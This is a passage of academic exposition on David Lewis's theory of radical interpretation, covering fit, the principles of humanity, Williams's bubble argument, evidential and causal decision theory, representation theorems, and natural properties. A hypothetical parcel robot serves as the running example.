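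Consider the parcel robot at its junction again. Suppose that a lamp hangs over the short corridor, and that the staff are supposed to switch it on whenever a pallet is in the way, though they sometimes forget to switch it on or off. Let C divide its probability as follows, where each cell stands for an enormous number of worlds:

| | Lamp dark | Lamp lit |
|---|---|---|
| Short corridor clear | 0.6 | 0.1 |
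| Short corridor blocked | 0.1 | 0.2 |

As before, V is 10 if the parcel arrives on time, 0 if the truck leaves without it and 6 if the truck has to wait. Assume that the robot's choice of corridor is no evidence about where the pallets are. If the lamp is dark, the probability that the short corridor is clear is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, so taking it has a desirability of about 8.6, compared with 6 for the long corridor. If the lamp is lit, the probability is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33, and the desirability of the short corridor falls to about 3.3, which is less than 6. So C and V fit the robot only if it would take the short corridor when the lamp is dark and the long one when it is lit.

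Now suppose nobody has ever switched the lamp on, and the robot has always taken the short corridor. C and V rationalise every trip it has made, but they might still not fit. If the robot would ignore a lit lamp, we need a different C, such as one on which the lamp has nothing to do with pallets. The short corridor then has a desirability of 7 whether or not the lamp is lit.

The 1974 principles, as Lewis worded them, don't include this distinction. Rationalisation covers only what Karl does, and Charity only the evidence he has had. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott (2023) argues that what Karl would do on other evidence is essential to the theory. Karl may be afraid of clowns even if he has never seen one, and his fear consists partly in the fact that he would run if he did. Elliott also points out that the definition connects an agent's states over time. If C and V describe the robot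 on Monday, then C conditioned on Monday's evidence, together with the same V, must describe it on Tuesday, so we can't choose its beliefs and desires separately for each trip.

This differs from Davidson's procedure of starting with preferences and calculating probabilities from them. Elliott gives an example to show that what someone would choose from fewer options may not reveal their original preferences. Karl is cycling towards another cyclist who is in the wrong lane. He would most like to change lanes. Failing that, he would rather carry on and let the other cyclist go round him than stop. But if he discovered that he couldn't change lanes, he might stop because he suspected that the other cyclist couldn't either. His choice would then reflect what he had just learned rather than his original preference. The definition of fit allows for this because it takes account of the evidence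 behind each choice.

The definition seems to assume things that Lewis's interpreter doesn't yet know. What counts as evidence for Karl depends on his experiences, and what counts as an option may depend on what he thinks he can do. Several critics have objected that Lewis therefore needs a separate theory of experience and choice. Elliott replies that Lewis meant to define experiences, options, beliefs and desires together. A state is a good candidate for the visual experience of something round if round things typically cause it and it leads to the right changes in belief. Elliott also discusses an agent, invented by J. R. G. Williams, who is always certain that the only thing she can do is what she then does. Since she sees no alternatives, every action is trivially her best, so rationalisation alone could never rule out interpreting anyone this way. But a reasonable person would not come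 to believe this on ordinary evidence, so the rest of the theory can rule the interpretation out.

Nobody has a probability for every possible world in their head, and Lewis called his own simplifications "dire". For example, they leave out changes in basic values and the limits of people's logical abilities. Lewis also didn't think people have to be ideally rational to have beliefs. According to Elliott, the standards that define belief and desire are those of someone rational enough to get by, so an interpretation that makes Karl as rational as possible may be wrong because it makes him too rational. This is a better account than Davidson's of people who handle probabilities badly, although Lewis never says how much rationality is enough.

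Fit also doesn't determine exact values. In the example with the lamp, any value between about 3.4 and 8.5 for a late parcel would have led to the same behaviour. This imprecision is harmless, but perverse interpretations can also fit the behaviour.

### The three limits of humanity

Lewis adds principles of humanity, his version of Grandy's principle, to exclude the perverse interpretations. Fit concerns a state's causes and effects, whereas humanity restricts the contents we may assign to it. Lewis describes three limits in *Reduction of Mind*, a 1994 survey of his views.

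One constraint is on basic desires. Lewis thinks a "bedrock craving for a saucer of mud" would be unintelligible, though he admits that there is no disputing about tastes. We could easily understand Karl if he wanted the mud to show to a geologist or to win a bet, but not if he wanted it for its own sake.

Another limit is on what an agent finds plausible before it sees any evidence, which affects how it learns. Suppose a robot finds the loading bay in its usual place every morning, and each time becomes more confident that the bay will have moved by the next day. After a thousand mornings it is almost certain. Its credences can obey the laws of probability throughout, and with suitably strange desires it might even make all its deliveries. But it learns backwards from experience, and we should not interpret any agent as learning this way if we can avoid it.

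The last limit is that the contents themselves must not be too gerrymandered. Here Lewis appeals to natural properties. An interpreter should presume, for instance, that people expect emeralds to be green rather than grue.

Naturalness doesn't explain the verdicts about the mud or the backward learner. A saucer of mud is no more gerrymandered than a bowl of soup, and "the bay has moved" is as ordinary a content as "the bay has stayed where it was". Requiring only natural contents would still let us ascribe the craving for mud and the backward learner's expectation. Elliott concludes that naturalness was only one factor among several, and that it mostly distracts readers from the rest of Lewis's theory. This seems to go too far. We can reject a robot that learns backwards without mentioning natural properties, but that doesn't rule out the robot that expects the bay to become a canal in 2030.

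The limit on contents excludes the perverse interpretation (b) of the parcel robot, on which the robot's desire switches from the bay to the canal in 2030. The limit on learning excludes (d), on which the robot mistakes the bay for the canal. Interpretation (c), on which the robot simply wants to make the movements it makes, resembles the craving for mud because we would want to know what the movements are for.

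The limit on basic desires also counts against (a), the interpretation that almost everyone accepts. A basic desire for parcels to be at a loading bay would be about as odd in a human being as a basic desire for them to be in a canal. As Elliott notes, the basic values that Karl shares with us in the 1974 paper are human values, because Karl is human, and Lewis would no doubt have allowed Martians to have others. So before we can apply this limit to the robot, we need some idea of what it makes sense for that kind of machine to want.

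The facts can override all of these presumptions. Someone with good enough reason to think that Karl craved mud could say so. On Elliott's reading, fit comes first, and humanity serves mainly to choose between interpretations that fit equally well. This affects how strong objections about weighing the constraints against one another are.

### Contents as labels for inner states

Lewis believes that beliefs and desires are real inner states which cause behaviour, although the theory so far might suggest that they are just a convenient summary of how an agent responds to evidence. According to folk psychology, each kind of mental state has a typical causal role, which consists of what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause in combination with other states. "Pain", for example, names whatever state typically has the causal role of pain. In us that is presumably some pattern of neural activity,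 but in principle it could be a pattern of charges on a silicon chip, or even the jangling of a vast collection of beer cans. This view is a form of functionalism, although Lewis wasn't sure that the label suited him.

On this view, a state's content is a label for its causal role. Davidson used temperature scales to argue that rival interpretations can be equally correct, and Elliott reports that Lewis used the same comparison in a letter to explain what contents are. We assign numbers to temperatures because the relations between the numbers match the relations between the temperatures. The number 100 doesn't make water boil. Similarly, we give the state that steers the robot to the bay the content "parcels at the bay" because of what the state typically does. Having that content isn't what makes it steer the robot there. A temperature scale also needs fixed points, such as a zero, and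 Elliott compares the principles of humanity to these.

Contents of this kind don't always match the way we talk. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, discusses Saul Kripke's example of Pierre, who has heard of London under the name "Londres" and believes that it is pretty. If Pierre had heard of Bristol under that name instead, we would say his belief was about Bristol. But everything in his head could have been the same, and the state would have had the same effects on his behaviour. Lewis therefore gives the state the same content in both cases, namely that the city Pierre has heard of as "Londres" is pretty.

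### Karl and others of his kind

Lewis also says in the postscripts that his original problem was too individualistic, because it asked only about Karl. He compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In this model, a certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in the machine. A defective 58C might get into the same state without the usual effects. If we knew only about that machine, we would have no reason to interpret the state as storing the number. But we know how the model works, so we say that the defective calculator has the number in its register too.

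Lewis thinks the same is true of people. An interpreter should look for a scheme that assigns beliefs and desires to physical states across Karl's whole kind, taking into account what its members would do in other circumstances. Under the best scheme, one state might be the belief that one is a fool and another the desire for fame. If Karl is in both states, he has that belief and that desire, even if nothing he does or would do suggests it, and even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would include neither. This lets Lewis say that someone who is completely and permanently paralysed can have a rich mental life.

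Suppose the parcel robot is one of 500 built to the same design. In 499 of them, a state S steers the robot to the loading bay, but in the last one a crossed wire makes S steer it into the canal. On Lewis's view, the last robot wants parcels at the bay, and a fault is preventing it from getting them there. If we judged by that robot alone, we would say that it wanted them in the canal.

It is strange that what Karl wants should depend on what goes on in other people. Lewis accepts this as a compromise. He wants to allow for exceptions like the defective calculator, but he is also drawn to the idea that Karl's states of mind belong to Karl alone. He makes this less troubling by pointing out that most members of a kind cannot be exceptions. He also admits that it may be unclear which kind matters, and that Karl's attitudes may then be indeterminate. Human brains might even vary so much that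 Karl's kind contains only Karl and the ways he might have been. It is at least as hard to say what kind a language model belongs to.

Elliott's undated draft *Of Mice and Madmen* raises a more serious problem. If "typical" means statistically typical, one individual makes almost no difference to what is typical of a large population. Elliott calculates that if someone from New York swapped places with someone two feet taller from Los Angeles, the average height in Los Angeles would change by only about 150 nanometres. One individual also makes little difference to a mental state's typical effects. Let S* be the state that every robot except number 12 is in when it is in S, and that number 12 is in when it is in some other state T, which makes it stop and recharge. Across the fleet, S* has almost the same typical effects as S. So a scheme that identifies the desire for parcels at the bay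 with S* fits almost as well as the usual scheme, but it ascribes that desire to number 12 whenever number 12 stops to recharge. In a population of billions, the difference in fit would be negligible. We could ascribe any consistent set of beliefs and desires to anyone in the same way.

Elliott offers this as a reason to refine Lewis's theory rather than abandon it. Restricting the contents to natural ones doesn't help, because both schemes use the same content and differ only in which physical state they attach it to. But S* is a gerrymandered state, so we could exclude it by preferring schemes that use more natural physical states. Elliott considers giving naturalness a further role in the theory. If the theory needs this kind of repair, naturalness may be less of a distraction than he suggests elsewhere.

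### Was Lewis an interpretationist?

Philosophers commonly describe Lewis as an interpretationist, which Elliott calls a myth. Elliott attacks the reading, which he finds in Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, Anandi Hattiangadi and several others, that for Karl to have certain beliefs and desires is just for him to behave in certain ways in response to certain evidence. Lewis explicitly rejected this as a form of behaviourism. In his words, the behaviourist interprets the subject, whereas we should interpret the inner state. Lewis took some of the blame for the misunderstanding. The 1974 paper began as a conversation with Davidson, and Lewis later thought he had conceded too much to find common ground.

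Elliott reads Lewis's talk of interpreters as only a way of presenting what folk psychology implies about the causal roles of beliefs and desires. He concedes that Lewis counts as an interpretationist if the term covers every view on which standards of rationality are part of what belief and desire are, but he sees little use for such a vague label.

Elliott is right about behaviourism, but the 1983 postscripts fit interpretationism rather well if it is defined more carefully, as the view that having a desire consists in being assigned it by the correct interpretation. Lewis writes there that the best scheme is automatically correct, and that to desire fame is to be assigned that desire by the best scheme for one's kind. He therefore held interpretationism in this sense, provided that the interpretation covers a whole kind and assigns contents to inner states.

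Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, finds a different theory in Lewis's work. On this reading, we should treat everything a person accepts as one large theory and interpret its words so that it comes out as nearly true as possible, while allowing its predicates to stand only for reasonably natural properties. This theory relies on naturalness much more than Elliott's version does. Lewis did defend it, but in reply to Putnam, who had posed the problem as one about language, and Lewis said he would rather have started with beliefs and desires. Stalnaker doubts that the account can be extended to thought without assuming that thoughts are structured like sentences, which Lewis wanted to avoid assuming. That doubt has less force against the account in terms of C and V, which assigns contents to an agent's whole system of beliefs and desires and doesn't require the system to have sentence-like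 parts.

Whichever reading is right, what an agent believes and wants still depends on which schemes satisfy the constraints. Considering Karl's whole kind instead of Karl alone doesn't rule out the perverse schemes, because an interpreter can misinterpret every member in the same way.

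## The proof that fit leaves beliefs and desires open

In 1983 Lewis gave a general recipe for misinterpreting an agent without any loss of fit. It turns any sensible interpretation that fits into an absurd one that makes the agent's behaviour rational after exactly the same courses of evidence. Lewis's very short statement of the argument works only on a theory of rational choice that he rejected, but a more elaborate version avoids this problem.

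### Swapping worlds

Lewis's argument concerns the functions C and V from his definition of fit, which give each possible world a probability and a value. It has six steps:

1. Call two worlds equivalent if the agent receives the same evidence and behaves in the same way in both. Every world then belongs to exactly one class of equivalent worlds.
2. A stream of evidence is true either in every world of a class or in none of them, and the same goes for a description of the agent's behaviour. So evidence rules out whole classes, never part of one.
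3. How desirable a behaviour is after any course of evidence therefore depends on only two numbers for each class: its total probability, and the average value of its worlds, weighted by their probabilities.
4. Take two worlds in the same class and exchange both their probabilities and their values. Neither of the two numbers changes.
5. The new interpretation therefore ranks the agent's possible behaviours just as the old one did, whatever the evidence. If the old one fits, so does the new one.
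6. Every ordinary world is equivalent to worlds where the usual regularities break down wherever the agent isn't looking, and to others where everything the agent never observes is horrible. By exchanging ordinary worlds for these, we can make the agent expect the first kind, want the second kind, or both.

The parcel robot sees and does exactly the same things throughout its working life in three hypothetical worlds, which differ only in where the trucks take the parcels after leaving the bay. The table uses figures that Elliott (2021) gives for a class of three worlds in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*. Each cell shows a probability followed by a value.

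| Destination of the parcels | Interpretation 1 | Interpretation 2 | Interpretation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.3, 9 | 0.1, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A disused depot | 0.2, 6 | 0.2, 6 | 0.3, 7 |
| The sea | 0.1, 3 | 0.3, 9 | 0.3, 7 |
| Total probability, average value | 0.6, 7 | 0.6, 7 | 0.6, 7 |

Interpretation 1 is the sensible one. Interpretation 2 swaps the customers and the sea, so the robot considers the sea the most likely of the three destinations and also likes it best. Interpretation 3 changes the numbers themselves, so the robot is certain that the parcels don't reach customers in this class and is indifferent between the depot and the sea. If the three interpretations match on all other classes, they imply the same movements in every situation the robot could meet.

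Unlike Putnam's reinterpretation of cats as cherries, the swap changes what the robot believes, because the parcels are in the sea in some worlds and with customers in others. Davidson's comparison with temperature scales therefore doesn't show that the swap is harmless.

### The bubble puzzle

*Representational Scepticism* (Williams 2016) starts with a single action. Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw, out of his reach. If he hits the near end, the notes will fly up and he can catch them, so he hits it. The obvious explanation is that he believes he lives in an ordinary world and would rather be rich in it than poor.

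Suppose instead that Karl believes things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him, and very differently beyond that. He would rather be rich than poor in such a world, and he doesn't care what happens in ordinary worlds, which he considers extremely unlikely. Hitting the seesaw is just as rational for this Karl. Given his strange belief, he doesn't need a desire to be rich in an ordinary world, because his desire to be rich in a strange one gives him reason to hit it.

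To show that the same can be done for everything Karl would ever do, Williams uses partitions. A partition divides the possible worlds into cells, so that each world is in exactly one cell. Choose a partition fine enough that every possible piece of evidence, every possible action and every combination of the two is made up of whole cells. These cells have the same role as Lewis's classes. Write p for probability and v for average value. If an action X is made up of the cells c₁ to cₙ, its value is

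v(X) = p(c₁ | X) × v(c₁) + … + p(cₙ | X) × v(cₙ).

The probability of a cell c in X, given X, is p(c) / p(X), where p(X) is the sum of the probabilities of the cells in X. So if two interpretations agree on the probability and value of every cell, they agree on the value of every action.

They still agree after the agent learns something. Suppose the agent learns E, which is also made up of whole cells. The new probability of any cell c in E is p(c) / p(E), which depends only on the probabilities of cells. The value of a cell is the average value of its worlds, and E includes either all of those worlds or none, so learning E doesn't change their relative probabilities. If the values of individual worlds stay fixed, the values of the cells do too.

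An interpreter can therefore assign any probabilities and values to the worlds in a cell, provided that the cell as a whole keeps its probability and value. The interpreter can exchange two worlds, as Lewis does, or move all of a cell's probability to one strange world. The interpreter can also spread the probability evenly and give every world in the cell the same value, which produces an agent who cares only about its own evidence and actions. That agent resembles interpretation (c) of the parcel robot, on which the robot wants only to make the movements that it makes.

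Williams uses "Karl's bubble" to mean a part of the world large enough to settle what evidence Karl receives and what he does. For every ordinary world there is another with an exact duplicate of the bubble and nothing outside it, and the two worlds are always in the same cell. So if fit were the only constraint, there would be no fact about whether someone looking through a telescope was thinking about distant stars or about a void in which everything nearby is as it would be if there were stars. More generally, we could not have determinate thoughts about anything beyond our bubbles.

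### Evidential and causal decision theory

In these proofs, the value of an action is the average value of the worlds where the agent performs it, weighted by how probable they are given that she does. This is evidential decision theory, on which the best action is in effect the one that would be the best news. Many philosophers reject it because of Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in a transparent box. It has also put $1,000,000 in an opaque box, but only if it predicted that you would leave the transparent one behind. Taking only the opaque box would be excellent news about what it contains. But its contents are already settled, and whatever they are, you will get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking only the opaque one.

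Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes. It divides the worlds according to their causal background, meaning the circumstances that the agent's action can't affect. It works out the value of the action against each background and averages the results, using the agent's credence in each background before she takes the action into account:

u(X) = the sum, over all backgrounds k, of p(k) × v(X and k).

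Lewis accepted causal decision theory, so Williams asks whether the swapping argument still works under that theory. In his example, a politician can announce a progressive tax or not. She is nearly certain that the world is uniform, but thinks there is a small chance that she lives in a bubble of normality surrounded by hellfire.

| World | Credence | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble, announce | 0.01 | −100 |
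| Bubble, refrain | 0.01 | −40 |
| Uniform, announce | 0.49 | 10 |
| Uniform, refrain | 0.49 | 0 |

Two of these figures differ from Williams's. He gives the uniform worlds credences of 0.48 each, so his credences total 0.98. He also gives the second world a value of −100, which would change the scores but not any of the politician's choices.

At first the two theories agree. Given either action, the chance of the bubble is 0.01 / 0.50, or 2%, which is also its chance before she considers her action. The scores are:

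- announce: 0.02 × (−100) + 0.98 × 10 = 7.8
- refrain: 0.02 × (−40) + 0.98 × 0 = −0.8

So she should announce. We can now swap the credences and values of the two worlds in which she announces. They are in the same cell because her evidence and action are the same in both. Announcing in the bubble now has credence 0.49 and value 10, and announcing in the uniform world has credence 0.01 and value −100. On evidential decision theory, announcing still scores 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−100) = 7.8, and refraining still scores −0.8.

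On causal decision theory we also need her credence in each background. The bubble worlds now have credences of 0.49 and 0.01, and the uniform worlds 0.01 and 0.49, so each background has a credence of 0.5. The scores become:

- announce: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45
- refrain: 0.5 × (−40) + 0.5 × 0 = −20

She should now refrain, so the new interpretation no longer fits a politician who announces. This is because the swap turned her action into evidence about her surroundings. Given that she announces, she is now 98% sure that she lives in the bubble, where announcing does some good, but given that she refrains, she is 98% sure that she doesn't. This favours announcing under evidential decision theory but makes no difference under causal decision theory, because a speech about tax can't start or put out a fire beyond the horizon.

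Lewis's argument therefore fails on his own theory of choice, but a larger swap repairs it. Instead of exchanging two worlds, exchange the backgrounds as a whole. Each bubble world receives the credence and value of the uniform world with the same action, and the reverse. The four rows then read 0.49 and 10, 0.49 and 0, 0.01 and −100, and 0.01 and −40. The bubble has a total credence of 0.98, and the causal scores are:

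- announce: 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−100) = 7.8
- refrain: 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × (−40) = −0.8

The politician again makes her announcement while 98% confident that hellfire surrounds her. Williams proves that such swaps preserve the causal value of every action, provided that each background leaves open the same evidence and actions as its replacement. Bubbles meet this condition by design. To reinterpret the parcel robot in the same way, we would swap the customers and the sea in every class at once, so that its actions never become evidence about where the trucks go.

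Elliott remarks that the difference between the two decision theories shouldn't matter much for Lewis's theory of content. That seems right about the conclusion, but causal decision theory rules out some perverse interpretations. An interpreter who accepts it can't swap just one pair of worlds if the two have different causal backgrounds.

### Why representation theorems do not help

Decision theory's representation theorems seem to contradict all this. According to these theorems, if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, they determine her probabilities and utilities. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage proved the best-known ones. Suppose that a late parcel is worth 6 to an agent, a punctual one 10 and a lost one 0. If she is indifferent between a late parcel for certain and a gamble that gives her a punctual parcel if the corridor is clear and a lost one otherwise, her credence that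 the corridor is clear must be 0.6. With enough such comparisons, we could work out the utilities as well. Lewis wrote in a letter that this project had inspired both Davidson and himself.

The theorems, though, start from an enormous number of preferences. Savage's theorem requires a preference between any two ways of attaching consequences to circumstances. One of these would be an act that gets the parcel onto the truck on time however many pallets are in the way, and even if the truck has already left. To learn all these preferences from an agent's choices, we would have to see her choose between propositions of every kind. But, as Williams says, nobody can choose whether a fly on Alpha Centauri keels over. If God offered Karl that choice, Karl would respond by nodding or pointing, and the proof already allows for such actions.

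Elliott accepts that Savage's requirement is less demanding for someone who cares about only two or three different consequences. But he sees a deeper difficulty, because choices don't reveal enough about preferences even when the agent has plenty of options. Suppose Karl ranks four options from first to fourth. When he takes the first, we learn nothing about how he ranks the other three. To find out, we would need him to learn only that he will take one of those three, but no sequence of sights and sounds has exactly that content.

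We could ask instead what Karl would do if he had fewer options. The example of the cyclist, who might stop if he found that he couldn't change lanes, already showed how this can go wrong. The problem gets worse as we remove more options. Someone deciding between a Thai restaurant and an Italian one could also dance like a chicken or sing a power ballad. To find out whether he prefers the dancing or the singing, we would have to imagine that he could do nothing else. If he believed that, he would have to rethink much of what he believes about the world, and his choice might tell us little about what he prefers now.

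Giving Karl unlimited power wouldn't help either. If he could make any proposition true, he would always choose the best world that his evidence allowed. Varying the evidence would show us how he ranks individual worlds, but not how likely he thinks they are or how much better one is than another. Elliott concludes that fit leaves more open than Lewis's proof shows. The proof allows an interpreter to change anything inside the cells, but an agent's choices also don't fully determine the probabilities and values of the cells themselves.

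Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, argue that anyone who relies on the existing theorems faces a trilemma. Either the theorems leave the correct interpretation underdetermined, or they don't apply to ordinary agents, or they require information that the interpreter can't have. They take this to undermine radical interpretation in general, including Lewis's version. Elliott replies that Lewis never claimed that preferences determine beliefs and desires. A theorem's axioms are usually stronger than those of the decision theory it is about, so an agent can follow the theory perfectly without satisfying the theorem's axioms. The trilemma is a good reason not to expect the theorems to settle what fit leaves open, but Lewis never expected them to and added further constraints instead.

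### Describing evidence and action

How much the proof leaves open depends on what we count as evidence and action. Suppose the robot's evidence is the pattern of light on its cameras. Then the same class contains a world where the place at the end of the corridor is a loading bay and a world where it is a canal that looks exactly like one. Swapping these two worlds gives the repaired versions of interpretations (b) and (d), on which the robot wants parcels in the canal after 2030 or all along.

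If the robot's evidence is instead that the loading bay is ahead, those worlds are in different classes, and this swap is no longer possible. But the trucks' destinations are still open, because the robot has no evidence about them. Williams makes the same point about a person who throws stones from a mountaintop and gazes at the stars. If what he does includes smashing houses with the avalanche he starts, and what he sees includes the stars, his bubble is vast, but it still has an edge, and we can still reinterpret his attitudes to whatever lies beyond it.

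The wider description also has a drawback, because saying that the robot's evidence is about a bay, and not about a pattern of light, already assigns a content to one of its states. Williams accepts this because he only wants to explain beliefs and desires in terms of perception and action. Lewis wanted to explain all four together from the physical facts. For him, the claim that the robot sees a bay is part of the interpretation, so the interpreter has to justify it along with the rest.

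At the other extreme, we could limit evidence to inner sensations and actions to efforts of will. The bubble would then contain only the agent's own mind. Williams points out that George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century idealist who held that ordinary objects are made up of ideas, could accept the proof in this case without becoming a sceptic about thought. If there is nothing outside minds for worlds to differ over, no two worlds share a cell, so there are no worlds to swap. But few people would deny that there is an external world to avoid an indeterminacy in what we think about it.

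### Uncertain evidence and changing values

The proof assumes that the agent becomes certain of its evidence, which is often unrealistic. Suppose that the robot glimpses the warning lamp through a cloud of dust and becomes 90% confident that it is lit. Richard Jeffrey's rule for such cases takes an average of what the agent would believe in each case:

new credence = 0.9 × (credence if lit) + 0.1 × (credence if dark).

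In the earlier example, the robot's credence that the short corridor was clear was 1/3 if the lamp was lit and 6/7 if it was dark, so its new credence is about 0.39. The short corridor is then worth about 3.9, and the robot should take the long one, which is worth 6. Williams shows that the proof still works with this rule. Two interpretations that agree on every cell also agree on what the agent would believe about the cells if the lamp were lit and if it were dark, so they agree on any average of the two.

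The proof may have a loophole. Suppose Karl's friends tell him that he lives in a bubble, and the direct effect of this experience is to set his credence that he does to 0.0001. Then whether he is in a bubble is one of the things his evidence is about, so bubble worlds and ordinary worlds never share a cell and we can't exchange them. But this reply needs a theory of which propositions an experience affects directly, and it seems more natural to say that Karl hears some words and draws a conclusion. Williams discusses an account by Wolfgang Schwarz on which every uncertain change of this kind works as if the agent had first become certain of some pattern of sensation. If that is right, the proof applies again in its narrowest form.

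The assumption that basic values never change is harder to defend, and Elliott shows that it matters how they change. Suppose people who are confident their partner loves them gradually come to care more about that partner's welfare. Two interpretations that differ on whether Karl has this confidence would then predict different choices a few years later, even if they predict the same choices now. Elliott doubts that values change systematically enough for this to remove much of the indeterminacy. One could add that a generalisation about love and welfare goes beyond fit, because it depends on what the beliefs and desires are about, while fit concerns only how credences and values combine.

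Elliott also considers assigning beliefs and desires to separate inner states, rather than assigning a total system of both to the agent's whole state. We could then ask what each state would do in combination with others. In the table of destinations, the credences of interpretation 1 combined with the values of interpretation 3 give an average of 6, while the credences of interpretation 3 with the values of interpretation 1 give 4.5. So if the robot's inner states can be recombined, we might be able to tell interpretations 1 and 3 apart. But this doesn't help with interpretation 2, which exchanges the customers and the sea, because making the same exchange in every state leaves the average of each combination unchanged.

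### Goals that concern what lies out of reach

Fit takes account of what a system would do on evidence it never receives, so the robot's attitudes to something aren't open just because it has never observed that thing. Suppose the robot would stop work if an engineer showed it a film of the trucks tipping its parcels into the sea. Any interpretation that fits has to account for this, even if nobody ever shows the robot the film.

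But the worlds where the robot sees the film are in different classes from the worlds where it doesn't. Its reaction constrains the probabilities and values of the first group. In the second group, we can still swap the customers and the sea. (On causal decision theory, this works if nothing the robot does affects whether it will see the film.) On the resulting interpretation, the robot wants its parcels to reach customers if someone shows it the film, and wants them to end up in the sea if nobody does. Almost everyone would say that the film revealed what the robot had wanted all along, and they may well be right, but this doesn't follow from fit.

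Waiting doesn't help either. The robot has the same evidence and makes the same movements in worlds that differ only after someone has scrapped it. If we describe its actions narrowly, we can never tell from fit whether the robot wanted the warehouse to thrive or burn down after that.

The rival interpretations predict the same behaviour from the robot in its present form, but the choice between them matters if the robot becomes able to observe more. Suppose the engineer gives it a satellite link that shows where every parcel goes, and that this leaves its credences and values as they were. Worlds that used to be in the same class no longer are. The robot would welcome news that the parcels reach customers on interpretation 1, and be disappointed by it on interpretation 2. Fit with everything the robot would have done before the upgrade gives us no reason to expect one reaction rather than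 the other. Lewis thought we do have a reason, because some contents are more eligible than others to be believed and desired.

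## Natural properties and eligible content

On one interpretation that fits the parcel robot, it wants its parcels to reach customers if someone shows it a film of where the trucks go, and to end up in the sea otherwise. Each destination is ordinary, but the combination has the same form as "green if examined before 2030, otherwise blue". Lewis thought that such contents are less eligible, meaning less fit to be thought or meant, because they involve less natural properties.

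### Natural properties

Lewis counts any class of possible things as a property, however miscellaneous the class, and a thing has the property if it belongs to the class. So there is a property that belongs only to the Eiffel Tower, your left shoe and all goldfish. Any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others. This is as true of two electrons as of an electron and a wardrobe, so we can't measure how alike two things are by counting the properties they share.

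Lewis therefore singles out a small minority of natural properties. Things that share a natural property resemble each other, and these properties also matter to what things can cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, naturalness has a maximum, and the properties that reach it are perfectly natural. Lewis expected physics to discover them, and his candidates include mass, charge and the "colour" and "flavour" of quarks. Sider (2024), in *Crash Course on Naturalness*, describes them as the most fundamental properties, which he suggests could mean that everything else depends on how they are distributed.

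Lewis leaves open what makes a property natural. Things with the property might literally have a component in common, as in David Armstrong's theory of universals, or it might be a basic fact that some classes are natural and others aren't.

### Degrees of naturalness

Being green, being a cat and being at a loading bay are not perfectly natural properties, so we need degrees of naturalness to describe them. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, contrast negative charge with the far less natural property of having negative charge or being part of a spoon. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, ranks silver things above metal things, followed by green things and then grue things. Even the class of grue things is far more natural than most classes, which are utterly miscellaneous.

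Lewis suggests that chains of definitions connect less natural properties to the perfectly natural ones, and that the longer the chain, the less natural the property. On the standard interpretation, according to Drobňák (2017), a property's degree of naturalness depends on the length of its definition in terms of fundamental properties. Lewis never worked this out in detail. In a letter that Schwarz (2019) quotes in *Lewis on magnetism*, Lewis accepts the idea but says he had no theory of what makes definitions simple.

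The proposal would answer Goodman's argument that neither "green" nor "grue" is simpler in itself. Suppose that the shortest definitions in terms of perfectly natural properties take 1,000 symbols for "green", 1,000 for "blue" and 500 for "examined before 2030". (These numbers are invented.) The definition of "grue" mentions each colour once and the date twice. Ignoring the few symbols for "and", "or" and "not", it takes

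1,000 + 500 + 1,000 + 500 = 3,000 symbols.

The definition of "bleen" is equally long. Someone who grew up with these words could define "green" as "grue and examined before 2030, or bleen and not examined before 2030". Written out in full, that takes 7,000 symbols, but the shortest definition of "green" still takes 1,000, because growing up with different words doesn't change which properties are perfectly natural. Likewise, however familiar someone is with the word "stowed", which means being at the bay before 2030 and in the canal afterwards, its full definition has to mention the bay, the canal and the date.

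We can't avoid degrees by accepting every property that has a finite definition of this kind. The definition of "grue" is finite, so grue would be as acceptable as green.

Things can also differ in naturalness. Lewis compares a cat called Bruce with a cat-shaped chunk of matter that follows a few steps behind him and consists of whatever happens to be there. Density and chemical composition change abruptly at Bruce's edges but little at the chunk's, and Bruce is involved in many more causal chains. Similarly, whenever the robot brings a parcel to the bay, a parcel-shaped region of air arrives just behind the parcel. If some things are more eligible than others, we have a reason to say that the robot wants to deliver the parcel and not the air.

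### Putnam's model-theoretic argument

Lewis first appealed to eligibility in reply to one of Putnam's arguments about language. Putnam reinterpreted "cat" to refer to cherries in a way that left the truth value of every sentence unchanged. The new argument goes further, because it turns false theories into true ones.

A detective might introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. The name then refers to the person who makes the detective's theory true, if there is one. This works because we already understand the detective's other words. Global descriptivism, as Lewis calls it, is the view that all our words get their meanings together in this way, so that any interpretation that makes our whole theory of the world true is correct.

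On this view it is far too easy to be right. Take a small theory with two sentences: "All whales are fish" and "Some fish are not whales". The first is false. But suppose that there are a spoon, a lemon and a candle on a table. Let "whale" apply to the spoon, and let "fish" apply to the spoon and the lemon. Both sentences are now true. The general method is as follows:

1. If a theory is consistent, there is some collection of objects, real or abstract, and some way of applying the theory's words to them that makes it true.
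2. Pair each of these objects with a different thing in the actual world. This requires only that the world contain enough things.
3. Let each name refer to the partner of the object it referred to before, and let each predicate apply to the partners of the objects it applied to.
4. The pattern of which predicates apply to which things is the same as before, so the same sentences are true.

There are countless ways to pair the objects, so countless interpretations make the theory true. Putnam concluded that an ideal theory, one that satisfies every test of observation and reasoning, could not be false. Lewis points out that the argument doesn't depend on the theory being ideal, so it would show that almost any consistent theory is true, including the one about whales. He thinks this is absurd and infers that a correct interpretation must do more than make our theory true.

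### Eligible referents

In 1980 Gary Merrill, who was not one of Putnam's opponents, suggested that they should require our words to refer to things and classes that are objectively marked off from the rest. In the simplest version, a predicate can apply only to a class of things that share some natural property. The spoon and the lemon share no natural property that the candle lacks, so "fish" can't apply to just those two. If we exclude interpretations like this, a consistent theory can be false.

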